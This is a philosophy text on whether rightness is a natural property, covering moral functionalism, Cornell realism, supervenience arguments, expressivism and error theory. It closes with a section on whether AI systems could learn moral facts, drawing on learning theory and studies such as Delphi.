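Reductive realists have two ways to search for the property identical to rightness without relying on Jackson's endless list. Moral functionalists start from what people already believe about right and wrong, and identify rightness as whatever property best fits those beliefs. Cornell realists, several of whom worked or studied at Cornell University in the 1980s, think we have to discover what goodness is, much as chemists discovered what water is.

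### Rightness as a role

Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, call our ordinary moral beliefs "folk morality" and divide them into three kinds. Input clauses go from non-moral descriptions to moral verdicts, internal role clauses connect moral words with each other, and output clauses connect moral beliefs with behaviour. A miniature folk morality might contain four platitudes, or claims that hardly anyone would dispute:

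1. Giving equally hungry children equal shares of a cake is fair. (input)
2. Fair actions are usually right. (internal role)
3. No action is both right and wrong. (internal role)
4. People who believe that an action is right are usually inclined to do it. (output)

We now replace "fair", "right" and "wrong" with the variables F, R and W:

There are properties F, R and W such that giving equally hungry children equal shares of a cake has F, actions with F usually have R, no action has both R and W, and people who believe that an action has R are usually inclined to do it.

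Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, and it contains no moral words. If T(F, R, W) stands for everything after "such that", we can define rightness as follows:

y is right ↔ ∃F ∃R ∃W [ T(F, R, W) ∧ y has R ]

An action is right if and only if it has the property that fills the "right" place in folk morality. Platitudes 2 and 3 connect moral words only with other moral words, but the definition isn't circular, because we replace all the moral words at once.

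We still have to find out which property plays the role of rightness, and Jackson and Pettit think that moral philosophers are already trying to do this. Critics of utilitarianism object that it would sometimes allow us to punish people we know to be innocent (an objection about input clauses), that it always requires us to do what is best, however demanding (internal role clauses), and that nobody could live up to it (output clauses). If utilitarians answered all these objections, it is hard to see what else they would need to do to show that utilitarianism is true. Functionalism explains why, since they would have shown that maximising happiness fits everything that gives "right" its meaning.

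This is a good argument for the method, but the method may not lead to a non-moral property. A follower of Moore could accept the definition and say that a non-natural property fills the place. Jackson and Pettit reply that a non-natural property is one we can pick out only in moral terms, whereas the definition picks out rightness without them. This reply seems insufficient, because "the property that fills this place" may refer to a non-natural property in the same way as "the property Moore discusses most in his first book". To exclude this possibility, functionalists need a further argument, such as Jackson's argument from supervenience.

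### Too many candidates, or none

The miniature theory has more than one solution. R could be maximising happiness and W failing to maximise it, or R could be satisfying the categorical imperative and W violating it. Williamson objects that the whole of folk morality may have the same problem. If its demands are weak enough to guarantee that some set of properties meets them, several sets may meet them.

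Suppose that punishing an innocent person would maximise happiness but violate the categorical imperative. The punishment is right by the definition above, because it has the R of the utilitarian set. It is also wrong by the matching definition of "wrong", because it has the W of the Kantian set. This contradicts platitude 3, that no action is both right and wrong. We could avoid the contradiction by requiring that only one set of properties fits, but then nothing is right if two sets fit.

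Functionalists can add more platitudes, such as "It is wrong to punish someone you know to be innocent", which would exclude the utilitarian set. But each addition makes it more likely that no property fits them all, especially since people's moral beliefs are inconsistent. Jackson and Pettit therefore base the definition on "mature folk morality", the theory people would converge on after removing contradictions and giving up attitudes they can't defend. They also accept a property that fits nearly all of the platitudes. Similarly, when physicists learned to split atoms, they stopped treating indivisibility as part of the meaning of "atom" rather than concluding that there were no atoms.

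Hatzimoysis (2002), in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited*, asks what mature folk morality would contain. If it contains only what all moral outlooks share, it will consist of trivialities such as "the virtuous person does the right thing", which tell us little about what rightness is. If it contains more substantial claims, anyone who rejects them is misusing moral words. But someone who says that rightness is protecting your friends and harming your enemies seems to be mistaken about morality rather than misusing the word "right".

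Jackson hopes that people will eventually agree about morality. Hatzimoysis answers that we could learn something about morality from their agreement only if they reached it through fair debate and critical reflection, and "fair" and "critical" are evaluative words. This is a serious problem for anyone who defines rightness by what people would agree on, because people might agree through propaganda instead.

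Jackson and Pettit admit that people may never converge. Different groups would then mean slightly different things by "right", and some of their moral disagreements would be merely verbal. There would be several answers to the question of which pattern rightness is, but each could still be a non-moral property.

### Goodness as something like health

Cornell realists compare goodness to health. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) explains, healthy people don't all look the same. Rosy cheeks are a sign of health, but a healthy person may be pale and a sick person flushed. We recognise health by its typical causes, such as food and clean water, and typical effects, such as energy and long life. Richard Boyd thinks goodness is also a complex natural property with typical causes, such as pleasure and honesty, and typical effects, such as human flourishing and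 political peace.

David Brink suggests more specifically that people, actions and policies are good insofar as they help to meet human needs and wants and develop human capacities. Peter Railton, whom the encyclopedia also counts as a Cornell realist, begins with what is good for one person. In his example, Lonnie doesn't know that he feels terrible because he is dehydrated. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's view drinking them is good for him. Don Loeb objects that we have no idea what we would want if we knew literally everything. This matters little for Lonnie, who lacks only one relevant fact, but it is more worrying for choices such as whether to have children.

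Boyd thinks a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. On his view, people could talk about water long before anyone knew its chemical composition because water affected how they used the word. "Good" could refer to a natural property in the same way, even if no description in other terms has the same meaning.

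The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* reports that the naturalist Nicholas Sturgeon regards moral properties as both natural and irreducible. In *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence*, Adams (2003) finds one obstacle to reduction in Boyd's theory, where the role of each ethical property includes its relations to others. If Sturgeon is right, goodness is part of the world that science studies, but we may be unable to say what it is without using moral words. His naturalism therefore doesn't require a non-moral pattern, and someone who believes in shapelessness could accept it.

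Gilbert Harman objected that we can't observe moral facts as we observe other natural facts. Cornell realists answer that we can't directly observe health either. We infer it from its signs, using background beliefs about its causes and effects, and scientists rely on background beliefs too. But people who disagree about which diet is healthy can wait and see who becomes ill. A utilitarian and a Kantian may agree about every effect of punishing an innocent person and still disagree about whether it is wrong, so it is harder to see what observation could settle their disagreement.

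### Is it an open question whether pleasure is good?

Moore thought he could refute any identification of goodness with a natural property. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasant things are good would be like asking whether pleasant things are pleasant. But we can sensibly doubt whether all pleasant things are good. Brooks (2019), in *General Arguments against Ethical Naturalism*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

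1. For any natural description N, it is an open question whether what is N is good. In other words, someone who understands the words can doubt it.
2. If the question is open, "N" does not give the meaning of "good".
3. If "N" does not give the meaning of "good", the two do not refer to the same property.
4. Therefore, goodness is not a natural property.

Cornell realists reject step 3. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but refer to the same thing.

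Functionalists reject step 2, because a truth about meaning needn't be obvious. Jackson compares moral definitions to long sums. We can sensibly doubt whether 9 + 38 + 11 + 35 + 1 + 12 + 8 + 6 + 3 + 5 + 17 is 145, although it is. Hatzimoysis objects that both sides of this equation obviously refer to numbers, whereas philosophers disagree about whether moral words refer to natural properties, or to anything at all. His objection shows that the sum gives no reason to accept a moral definition, but Jackson needs only an example of a question that stays open to a competent person although reflection alone can settle it.

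Moore might appeal to the fact that so many definitions of "good" have failed. Stephen Finlay points out that we should expect this even if "good" has a definition, because every definition except the correct one will be false. So the open question argument doesn't refute either kind of naturalism, though Finlay's point doesn't help us find the correct definition.

### Could "right" refer to a rival pattern?

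Boyd's theory of reference causes a different problem. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, the lakes on a planet called Twin Earth contain a clear, tasteless liquid that its inhabitants call "water" but that isn't H₂O. Most philosophers agree that their word "water" refers to that liquid. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" to praise actions and guide behaviour, as we do, but a different property regulates their use of the word. Suppose our use of "right" tracks what maximises happiness, while theirs tracks what satisfies the categorical imperative.

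On Boyd's theory, the word "right" on Moral Twin Earth refers to a different property from ours. If we say that lying to spare someone's feelings is right and they say that it isn't, both of us may be speaking truly. We would be like two people who seem to disagree about whether the president is a crook but are talking about the presidents of different countries. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996) argues that the theory therefore leads to the relativism Boyd wanted to avoid. Yet surely we and they really do disagree about lying.

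In *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, Geirsson replies that people can disagree even if their words refer to different properties. If one parent says "Let's go to the beach" and the other says "Let's stay at home", they disagree about what to do, though neither has denied a fact the other stated. This reply explains why we would argue with the people on Moral Twin Earth, but it doesn't show that either side would be wrong about a moral fact, as many realists want to show.

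The objection also leaves open whether the property we refer to is natural. Boyd accepted that each community might be investigating something that exists independently of its beliefs. Non-naturalists have a similar problem. As Jackson and Pettit point out, they have to explain how one person's "right" picks out the same non-natural property as another's.

But the objection matters for anyone trying to find out which property rightness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which half the world used "water" for the liquid in rivers and the other half used it for the alcohol in beer and wine. Chemists would then have had no basis for saying that water was H₂O rather than C₂H₆O. Similarly, if different properties regulate different people's use of "right", investigating what regulates it won't tell us which of those properties is rightness.

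### Are moral facts too different to be natural?

If moral and natural properties are too different to be identical, as Parfit and Enoch believe, we can reject every candidate pattern without examining each one. Bedke (2020), in *What Normativity Cannot Be*, accepts that our concepts rule out some identities, such as justice being the number 4. But this doesn't show that they rule out identity with every natural property. Our concepts may leave open whether rightness is identical to maximising happiness, as the concept of water left open whether water was H₂O.

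Mark Schroeder has an explanation of why moral and natural facts seem so different. He thinks we can define all normative words, such as "good" and "ought", in terms of reasons, but can't define "reason" in natural terms. Normative words are therefore closely connected in meaning to each other but not to natural words, so the two subjects would seem unrelated even if being a reason were a natural property. Non-naturalists can reply that we should expect this lack of connection if they are right. Since both sides predict that moral and natural facts will seem different, the impression is weak evidence for either.

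Bedke suggests that the argument would work if moral concepts revealed the nature of the properties they are about. Anyone who understood "right" would then know what rightness is, and could see that it isn't a natural property, just as we can see that a river isn't a sonnet. But he admits that the claim that moral concepts do this is highly controversial. People who understand "right" have disagreed for centuries about what rightness is, which is hard to explain if the concept reveals it.

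Parfit also objected that natural facts are not about what matters. Naturalists may have to concede part of this objection. Railton accepts that moral facts, as he defines them, might not give everyone a reason to act. Someone could agree that he has found a useful natural property but still think morality must give reasons to everyone, including people who don't care about it.

### What are we thinking of when we think about what we ought to do?

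Suppose that being what one ought to do is the same property as maximising happiness, and that, as with water and H₂O, nobody could learn this just by reflecting on the words. Someone could then rationally deny that the two are the same. In *The Normative Property Dualism Argument*, Hambly (2025) asks how such a person would picture the world.

In other cases, we can say which properties a person uses to think of something. Hesperus and Phosphorus are two names for Venus. Someone who denies that Hesperus is Phosphorus thinks of Venus both as the first heavenly body visible in the evening and as the last one visible in the morning, and believes that these are different things. When someone denies that rightness is a particular non-moral pattern, which property do they use to think of what they ought to do?

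- **A property they can describe in non-normative terms.** Someone who knew all the non-normative facts could then work out what they ought to do just by reflecting on the word "ought". But naturalists of this kind deny that anyone could do so.
- **A normative property.** According to the theory, this too is identical to some natural property, and reflection alone can't reveal the identity. We then have to ask by means of what property people think of *it*, and so on without end. Nobody has infinitely many ways of thinking about what they ought to do.

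Janice Dowell and David Sobel suggest that people might think of what they ought to do as the property that a certain group of actions share. Hambly seems right to answer that people would first have to find out that those actions are what they ought to do, and so would need some other way of thinking about the property.

Naturalists can more plausibly deny that someone who rejects a true identity must be picturing a possible world. We can mistrust Jackson's long sum without picturing any possible situation in which those numbers add up to something else. Hambly could reply that this is because we can check a sum, but not this kind of moral identity, by reflection alone. But it isn't clear why that should make a difference, and Hambly admits that the case for the premise is not conclusive.

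This objection directly challenges the claim that moral and natural properties are identical, unlike the objection about reference. But it applies only to identities we can't discover by reflection. Functionalists can avoid it because they think reflection on moral words, together with the non-moral facts, is enough to discover the identities. Naturalists who think moral properties depend on natural ones without being identical to them can avoid it too.

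### Would knowing what is right settle what to do?

Suppose that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that the visitors from Moral Twin Earth use "ought" to refer to a different property, which letting the five die has. We can then say that we "twin-ought" to let the five die. Someone who knows all the facts about both properties can still wonder whether to do what they ought or what they twin-ought to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, calls this practical question a "new open question".

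Saying that we ought to do what we ought to do doesn't help, because we also twin-ought to do what we twin-ought to do. It also doesn't help if our property is more natural than theirs, meaning that it marks a deeper division in the world. Clarke-Doane borrows an example from Matti Eklund in which everything one community calls "tasty" contains a certain chemical element. Their word may refer to a more natural property than another community's word, but that doesn't mean they have better taste in food.

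The most obvious reply is that knowing what we ought to do settles what to do. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If "settles" describes a factual relation, there is also a relation of "twin-settling", and we can ask which of the two to care about. If it expresses a commitment to act, the commitment, rather than knowledge of a fact, ends our deliberation.

This doesn't count against the claim that rightness is a non-moral property. Clarke-Doane accepts that there are moral facts and that we can know them, and the argument works just as well if they are non-natural. It is more of a problem for Enoch, who thinks that normative facts are for deciding what to do, than for a naturalist like Railton, who never expected moral facts to guide everyone. If no fact could settle what to do, it may be unreasonable to complain that moral facts can't. According to Clarke-Doane, the only people who avoid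 the problem are those who think that judging what we ought to do is deciding what to do, not forming a belief about a property.

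## Do views without moral properties avoid the problem?

Particularists, non-naturalists and reductive realists all assume that someone who calls an action wrong is trying to describe it. Expressivists reject this assumption. On their view, to judge an embezzlement wrong is to be against it, or to plan not to do such a thing, so we needn't ask which property "wrong" refers to. Error theorists accept the assumption but think the descriptions are always false, as it was always false to call someone a witch. Neither view has to explain how wrongness could be distinct from an action's non-moral features yet never vary unless they do. Some expressivists have also used supervenience to argue against realism, the view that moral properties exist and that some things have them.

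### Blackburn's mixed worlds

Simon Blackburn first published the best-known argument of this kind in 1971. It starts from two claims about the meaning of moral words:

1. No non-moral description of an action entails, by meaning alone, that the action is wrong. That is why a utilitarian and a Kantian can disagree about an embezzlement without misusing the word.
2. If two actions are exactly alike in every non-moral respect, then by meaning alone either both are wrong or neither is.

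Suppose that two managers in the same world commit duplicate embezzlements. By the first claim, the meaning of "wrong" leaves open whether each embezzlement is wrong. By the second claim, only two of the four combinations of verdicts make sense, those that give both embezzlements the same verdict, though the first claim might lead us to expect that all four would. With ten duplicates, only two of the 1,024 combinations would make sense. Blackburn called a world with any of the other combinations a mixed world, and asked why we can't make sense of one.

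Blackburn thought that realists have no answer. They believe that "wrong" picks out a property, and the first claim implies that the word's meaning doesn't tie this property to any particular non-moral description. So they should expect to be able to conceive of two duplicates, only one of which has the property. Blackburn compares the realist's position, in a passage quoted in *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism*, to believing that two kinds of people can exist but that there is "a ban on them travelling to the same place".

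### What realists can say

Sydney Shoemaker and James Dreier object that supervenience is strong, not weak. Duplicates of St Francis must match in goodness even in different worlds, so the ban on mixed worlds isn't an isolated rule that needs its own explanation. Shoemaker concludes that Blackburn was "trying to explain a non-fact".

Blackburn could reply that his question was about meaning. Perhaps embezzlements like the manager's are wrong in every possible world, but someone can understand "wrong" without knowing that. They can still rule out mixed worlds. Blackburn wanted to know how they can be sure that duplicates match morally before they know which actions are wrong.

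Dreier also suggested that realists could explain this if it were a conceptual truth that moral properties are natural properties. *Blackburn's Supervenience Argument Against Moral Realism* develops an explanation along these lines, using Gareth Evans's example of "Julius", a name for whoever invented the zip. The inventor was Whitcomb Judson, but you can understand the name without knowing that. If two people have exactly the same acquaintances, you can tell at once that either both know Julius or neither does. But if you learn that they both know Whitcomb Judson, you can't infer from the meaning of the name alone that they know Julius.

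The Julius case has the same structure as the puzzle about mixed worlds, yet nobody would conclude from it that Julius didn't exist. If "wrongness" names whichever non-moral property plays a certain role, as moral functionalists think, we can know that duplicates match in wrongness without knowing which property wrongness is. Reductive realists therefore have a convincing answer to Blackburn. Non-naturalists can't use it, because they deny that wrongness is any of the non-moral properties that duplicates share.

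Shafer-Landau (1994), in *Supervenience and moral realism*, also says that naturalism would answer the argument, and adds two other replies. The first is that the argument, if it worked, would count against realism about every subject, so morality has no special problem. The example of Julius gives this some support, since it shows the same pattern outside morality. The second reply is that supervenience no more needs a defence than Leibniz's law does. This comparison is weaker, because Leibniz's law concerns a single thing, which obviously can't both have a property and lack it, while the two embezzlements are separate actions.

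Ridge (2007), in *Anti-Reductionism and Supervenience*, criticises Shafer-Landau's later proposal that non-moral facts constitute moral ones. Even if certain features constitute wrongness in our world, it doesn't follow that they do so in every other world. Ridge reports that Shafer-Landau has since abandoned the proposal, mainly because of this objection.

Ridge argues that realists can't explain supervenience just by saying it is part of what we mean by "good". He imagines a word "shmood", which refers to a property exactly like goodness except that it doesn't supervene on anything. Realists would have to explain why people everywhere talk about what is good instead of what is shmood. If they answer that there couldn't be such a property as shmoodness, they have to explain why not, which is the original problem of explaining why moral properties must supervene.

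Strandberg (2023), in *Realist dependence and irrealist butterflies*, tries to explain supervenience by appealing to reasons. Strandberg adopts Dreier's mixed reading, on which it is a conceptual truth that some non-moral features guarantee each moral property. On this reading, someone misunderstands "right" if they say that an action is right because it maximises happiness, but that another action might maximise happiness without being right. According to Strandberg, the conceptual truth holds because calling an action right implies that there is a moral reason to do it, and such a reason consists of the non-moral features that guarantee rightness. But like the buck-passing explanation of supervenience, this does not explain why features that give us a reason in one case must do so in every exactly similar case.

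### Why expressivists think we must judge duplicates alike

Ridge points out that expressivists have an easier task than realists. They only have to explain why a practice has a certain rule, not why two sets of properties always go together. Expressivists have offered three main explanations.

Hare thought we use moral language partly to teach people our standards. If a parent tells a child that it was wrong to take a friend's toy, the child is supposed to learn how to behave next time. If the parent condemned one such act but praised an exact duplicate, the child could not learn a standard from them.

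Blackburn explains supervenience by the purpose of moralising, which is to choose between options, and to influence what other people choose, on the basis of what the options are like. Someone who approved of one embezzlement and condemned its duplicate would not help a manager decide what to do.

Gibbard thinks that judging what someone ought to do is planning what to do if one were in their situation, even if one could never be in it. A plan can distinguish situations only by their factual features. Suppose you plan to refuse the money if you are the first manager and to take it if you are the second. You couldn't tell from your circumstances which manager you were, so you couldn't follow the plan, and Gibbard concludes that it isn't really a plan.

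Critics including Nick Zangwill and Nicholas Sturgeon object to the first two explanations, arguing that a rule can be useful without being part of what a word means. Charging everyone the same for identical loaves is useful, but a baker who doesn't do so still understands the word "price". Similarly, Hare and Blackburn may have shown that inconsistent moral judgements would be unhelpful, but they needed to show that such judgements make no sense.

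Supervenience also extends far beyond the cases in which consistent moral views have practical benefits. A parent and child benefit from agreeing about what to do with other people's toys, but not from having consistent views about two duplicate actions in a universe with completely different laws of physics. Expressivists might answer that thinking about imaginary cases prepares us for real ones, which is true of many imaginary cases but hardly of all possible ones.

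Strandberg argues that requiring consistency only within each world, which might seem to let Blackburn avoid this difficulty, would make moral thought experiments useless, because we couldn't apply our verdict on an imaginary case to a real one. Expressivists therefore seem to need consistency across worlds, and it is difficult to justify all of that consistency by its usefulness.

Gibbard can avoid the problem about remote cases, because his plans can cover any possible situation. Sturgeon asks instead why planners have to be so consistent, and why someone who discovers that two of their plans conflict should feel obliged to revise them rather than just be amused. An expressivist could say that we disapprove of inconsistency. *Expressivism, Constructivism, and the Supervenience of Moral Properties* (2012) objects that this disapproval is only an attitude people happen to have, so it can't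 explain why every competent speaker must judge duplicates alike.

### Wanting to help Fred because he is Fred

Duplicates are still two different people, and we can care which is which. Parents offered an exact duplicate of their child in exchange for the original would probably refuse. Although Atiq is an expressivist, Atiq (2020) uses such attitudes in *Supervenience, Repeatability, & Expressivism* to argue that the standard expressivist explanations of supervenience fail.

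Suppose you want to help Fred but not Bob, who is exactly like him, simply because Fred is Fred. This desire may be unfair, but it is possible. If moral judgements just express desires, you can sincerely and intelligibly judge that you ought to help Fred and not Bob.

Gibbard might reply that moral judgements express something closer to an intention than a desire. You can't intend to do something unless you think you have some chance of succeeding, and you couldn't expect to tell Fred from his duplicate except by luck. But then some judgements that clearly make sense would be meaningless. Imagine Joe could cure cancer by turning a light switch on and off repeatedly, but has no way of knowing this. We can say that Joe ought to do it, and people can disagree about whether that is true. Nobody in Joe's position could intend to cure cancer this way, so the judgement can't express an ordinary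 intention. Perhaps it expresses what we would intend if we knew everything about Joe's situation. But someone who knew everything could also tell which person was Fred, so they could intend to help only him.

Expressivists could stipulate that moral attitudes must ignore who is who. But realists could build the same restriction into moral words, so expressivists would lose their advantage. Atiq recommends treating supervenience as an ordinary moral truth, which we accept because we think that people are equal and that it is good to treat them impartially. This plausibly explains what is wrong with favouring Fred. But an expressivist who accepts it must give up Blackburn's second claim, and with it the argument against realism, because someone who judged duplicates differently would be making a moral mistake rather than misusing a word.

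### What if expressivists believe in moral properties?

Blackburn and Gibbard now accept much of what realists say about moral truth. In the programme he calls "quasi-realism", Blackburn starts with attitudes and tries to justify saying that moral judgements can be true, and even that actions have moral properties.

Dreier (2015), in *Explaining the Quasi-Real*, argues that quasi-realists then seem to face the same problem as realists. They have explained why we must *judge* the two embezzlements alike, but not why the embezzlements must *be* alike. If astrologers had a rule that people born at the same moment must get the same forecast, the rule would explain why the forecasts matched, but not why those people's lives should match. Dreier thinks quasi-realists haven't yet explained why the embezzlements themselves must be alike, but sees some reasons for optimism.

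A quasi-realist could answer that attributing the property of wrongness to both embezzlements is just another way of condemning them, so there is nothing further to explain. This answer works only if talk of moral properties adds nothing to moral judgements. Realists might then be able to respond in similar ways. Streumer (2025) argues in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that reductive realists can copy the quasi-realists to answer the charge of relativism, and that the remaining difference between the two views is unimportant. If this is right, supervenience gives us little reason to prefer expressivism, since reductive realists can explain it too.

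### Does error theory explain supervenience?

If nothing is ever right or wrong, no two actions can differ in being right or wrong. Error theory therefore seems to imply supervenience without any further assumptions.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, error theory doesn't automatically avoid the problem if wrongness just happens not to exist in our world. Two duplicates in some other world might still differ in wrongness. Christian Coons has used supervenience to argue against this kind of error theory. One difficulty is that if the manager's embezzlement isn't wrong but some possible embezzlement is, then by strong supervenience the two must differ in some non-moral respect. The error theorist would have to say which non-moral feature the actual embezzlement lacks.

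Error theorists who think wrongness is impossible avoid this problem, since duplicates cannot differ in a property that nothing could have. But if supervenience is a conceptual truth, they would have to show that meaning alone makes wrongness impossible, as it does a married bachelor. Many error theorists would find that hard to accept.

If nothing can be wrong, as error theory holds, then no two actions can differ in wrongness. It follows trivially that wrongness supervenes on the complete non-moral base, but also that it supervenes on the colour of the agent's shoes. Error theory therefore can't explain why we find the first claim obvious and the second absurd.

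Ridge's way of stating supervenience is more helpful here because it concerns what moral properties would have to be like *if* there were any, so error theorists can accept it. The error theorist J. L. Mackie doubted that anything could be like that. He asked what connects an action's cruelty with its wrongness when we call it wrong because it is cruel, and how we could detect the connection. But error theorists still have to explain why our concept of wrongness includes the supervenience requirement. They could say, with Hare or Blackburn, that the requirement makes moral language useful, but then they also face the objection about usefulness and meaning.

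### A theory that nobody can believe

Streumer extends error theory to all normative properties, including that of being a reason for belief. Laskowski, in *Reductivism, Nonreductivism and Incredulity About Streumer’s Error Theory*, describes how Streumer argues against a dozen or so rival views until only error theory is left. The central argument combines one conclusion from each of the two main kinds of realist:

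1. If there were normative properties, they would be identical to descriptive ones. (Reductive realists agree.)
2. Normative properties can't be identical to descriptive ones. (Non-naturalists agree.)
3. So a normative property would have to be both descriptive and not descriptive, which is impossible.

Streumer also rejects expressivism, and so concludes that our normative judgements are beliefs that ascribe properties nothing could have. The first step of the argument uses Jackson's argument from supervenience, so Streumer needs supervenience to constrain what normative properties would be like if they existed, which the trivial version wouldn't do.

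Stratton-Lake objects that Streumer is asking us to give up the wrong belief. The first step relies on the principle that predicates which fit the same things in every possible world ascribe the same property. If accepting that principle means denying that rape is wrong, Stratton-Lake thinks it is sensible to reject the principle. That would leave the second step, which supports non-naturalism. The objection seems right, because philosophers who have no interest in morality already disagree about whether the principle is true of triangles.

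Streumer argues that we can't fully believe error theory. If the theory is true, there are no reasons to believe anything, including the theory itself, and anyone who understood and believed it would know this. But according to Streumer, we can't believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it, unless the belief is compulsive or deluded. Hyun and Sampson (2014) offer several objections to this argument in *On Believing the Error Theory*, and Stratton-Lake also thinks that people can believe the theory. One might doubt the premise about belief, since perhaps it is only irrational, not impossible, to keep a belief that you think you have no reason to hold.

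Streumer considers it an advantage of error theory that we can't believe it. Critics say that error theory must be false because it implies that nothing is wrong with torture, and Streumer answers that the theory seems so implausible because we can't believe it. *Error Theory, Unbelievability and the Normative Objection* argues that this defence fails even if we can't believe the theory. Nobody can believe that 2 + 2 = 5 either, and that is no reason to suspect that it might be true. At most, Streumer has given another explanation of why we resist error theory. We can accept that explanation and still be much more confident that torture is wrong than that properties with the same possible instances are always identical.

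## Could an AI system learn or track moral facts?

If error theory is true, there are no moral facts for anyone to learn. Otherwise, an AI system might learn from examples to tell right actions from wrong ones, as such systems already learn to tell cats from dogs. The system would track moral facts if its verdicts reliably matched them, even in cases outside its training, and it wouldn't need to understand what wrongness is to do so.

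Supervenience means that the non-moral features of a case fix whether the action is right, so there is something to learn. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone could work out the verdicts on new cases from the verdicts on old ones.

### A table with 1,024 entries

Suppose only ten yes-or-no features ever matter morally, such as whether an action saves a life or breaks a promise. There are then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case. Supervenience requires one verdict for each kind, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables of verdicts, a number with 309 digits. If any of these tables might be the true one, a learner who has seen the verdicts on 1,023 kinds still knows nothing about the last, because two tables fit those verdicts and disagree about the remaining kind.

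Now suppose the learner knows the form of the rule that the true table follows. Each feature has a positive or negative weight, and an action is right if the weights of its features add up to more than some threshold. Anna's moral reasons worked like this, with 5 for the neighbour's need, −4 for the broken promise and a threshold of 0.

How many examples it takes to learn a rule from a given family depends on the family's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of cases for which the rules can produce every possible combination of verdicts. For rules that compare a weighted sum of ten features with a threshold, it is 11. One such set of 11 contains the case with none of the features and the ten cases with exactly one each. We can choose the threshold to give either verdict on the case with no features, and then choose each weight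 to give either verdict on the case with that feature alone. The rules cannot produce every combination of verdicts for any set of 12 cases.

| Family of rules | Tables it can produce | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Any verdict on any kind of case | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 1,024 |
| Weighted thresholds | fewer than 2⁸⁰ | 11 |
| An odd (or even) number of features from a chosen group | 2,048 | 11 |

The number of examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. With a dimension of 11, about 220 examples are enough in principle to keep the average error on further cases to at most 5 per cent.

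The last row of the table includes codes on which an act is right if it has an odd number of features from a certain group. Someone who considers such a code can learn it easily, but no weighted threshold can reproduce it once the group contains two or more features. So for a system to learn which actions are right, they must follow a pattern that the system can pick up. Even a system that fits all its examples may still judge new cases wrongly.

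These results assume that the verdicts in the examples are correct and that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Both assumptions are doubtful in ethics, especially if new technology creates situations nobody has faced before.

A system might also learn the right rule but be unable to apply it. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) illustrates the problem with a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but disgusting together, much as particularists say that pleasure can make a hanging worse. To be sure of finding the best salad, you would have to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, and considering one per second would take about 34 years. Stenseke finds similar obstacles in utilitarian, rule-based and virtue-based ethics, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.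 But people face the same obstacles, and we can tell that embezzlement is wrong without comparing every possible plan of action. Even if perfection is impossible, a system might still track moral facts well enough to be useful.

### What the three positions imply

If right actions share no non-moral pattern, a list matching non-moral descriptions to correct moral verdicts would be like an arbitrary one, and no set of non-moral examples could justify a verdict on a new kind of case. Jackson, Pettit and Smith raised the same problem about human learners. A particularist might reply that language models don't start from non-moral features. They learn by predicting text in which people call actions cruel, loyal or petty, so they may pick up moral similarities that a list of non-moral features would miss.

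This reply has a limit, because a model reaches its verdict by performing a calculation on strings of words, and we could describe that calculation without using moral terms. If the model kept giving correct verdicts on new cases described neutrally, right actions would have a pattern in the undemanding sense Jackson, Pettit and Smith have in mind. Someone who thinks right actions are shapeless should therefore expect such a system to give wrong verdicts eventually.

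If wrongness is a further, non-natural property, neither people nor AI systems can detect it directly, because it has no effects. Both have to rely on the non-moral features that go with it, so an AI system would need the right principles linking the two, such as a moral law that pain is bad. With those principles, it could track wrongness just as well as if wrongness were itself a non-moral pattern.

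In the forum post *Value learning for moral essentialists*, Steiner addresses people who think we know about goodness through some contact with a "goodness-essence" and doubt that an AI could have such contact. Steiner answers that the AI could learn from us. You can know that lithium is the third element without doing the experiments, because you learned it from a trustworthy source. This is a good reply if people do know some moral facts, however they came to know them. It helps contingentists less, because an AI trained on the same books in the utilitarian and Kantian worlds would give the same verdicts in both, and would be wrong in at least one.

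If rightness is a non-moral pattern, learning it is in principle like learning any other category. *MoralReason* (2025) gives some evidence that language models can apply a learned moral theory to new cases. The experiment paired 680 ambiguous scenarios with utilitarian, deontological (duty-based) and virtue-based reasoning. After training, the models' scores for agreeing with the chosen theory on unfamiliar scenarios rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. But the researchers chose which theory to teach, and the training would have worked just as well if that theory were false.

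### Human verdicts as a stand-in

The labels on moral training examples record people's judgments, because nobody can observe the moral facts directly, so a system that learns from these labels may learn what people call right rather than what is right.

The best-known early example is Delphi, a language model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Delphi labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples outside its training data, its judgements were correct 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general-purpose model.

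"Correct" here means that Delphi agreed with the human label, and Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a system for predicting people's judgements. Its success is good evidence that those judgements follow a pattern a machine can learn. It is weaker evidence against shapelessness, because people may be wrong about what is right and because some of the descriptions, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", already contained an evaluation.

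Suppose people judge 900 of the 1,024 kinds of case correctly and all make the same mistakes about the other 124. A system that learned their verdicts perfectly would get those 124 wrong, and more examples labeled by the same people wouldn't help. Careless mistakes by individuals matter less, because they tend to cancel out. The more worrying mistakes are those nearly everyone makes, such as accepting slavery in a society that depends on it.

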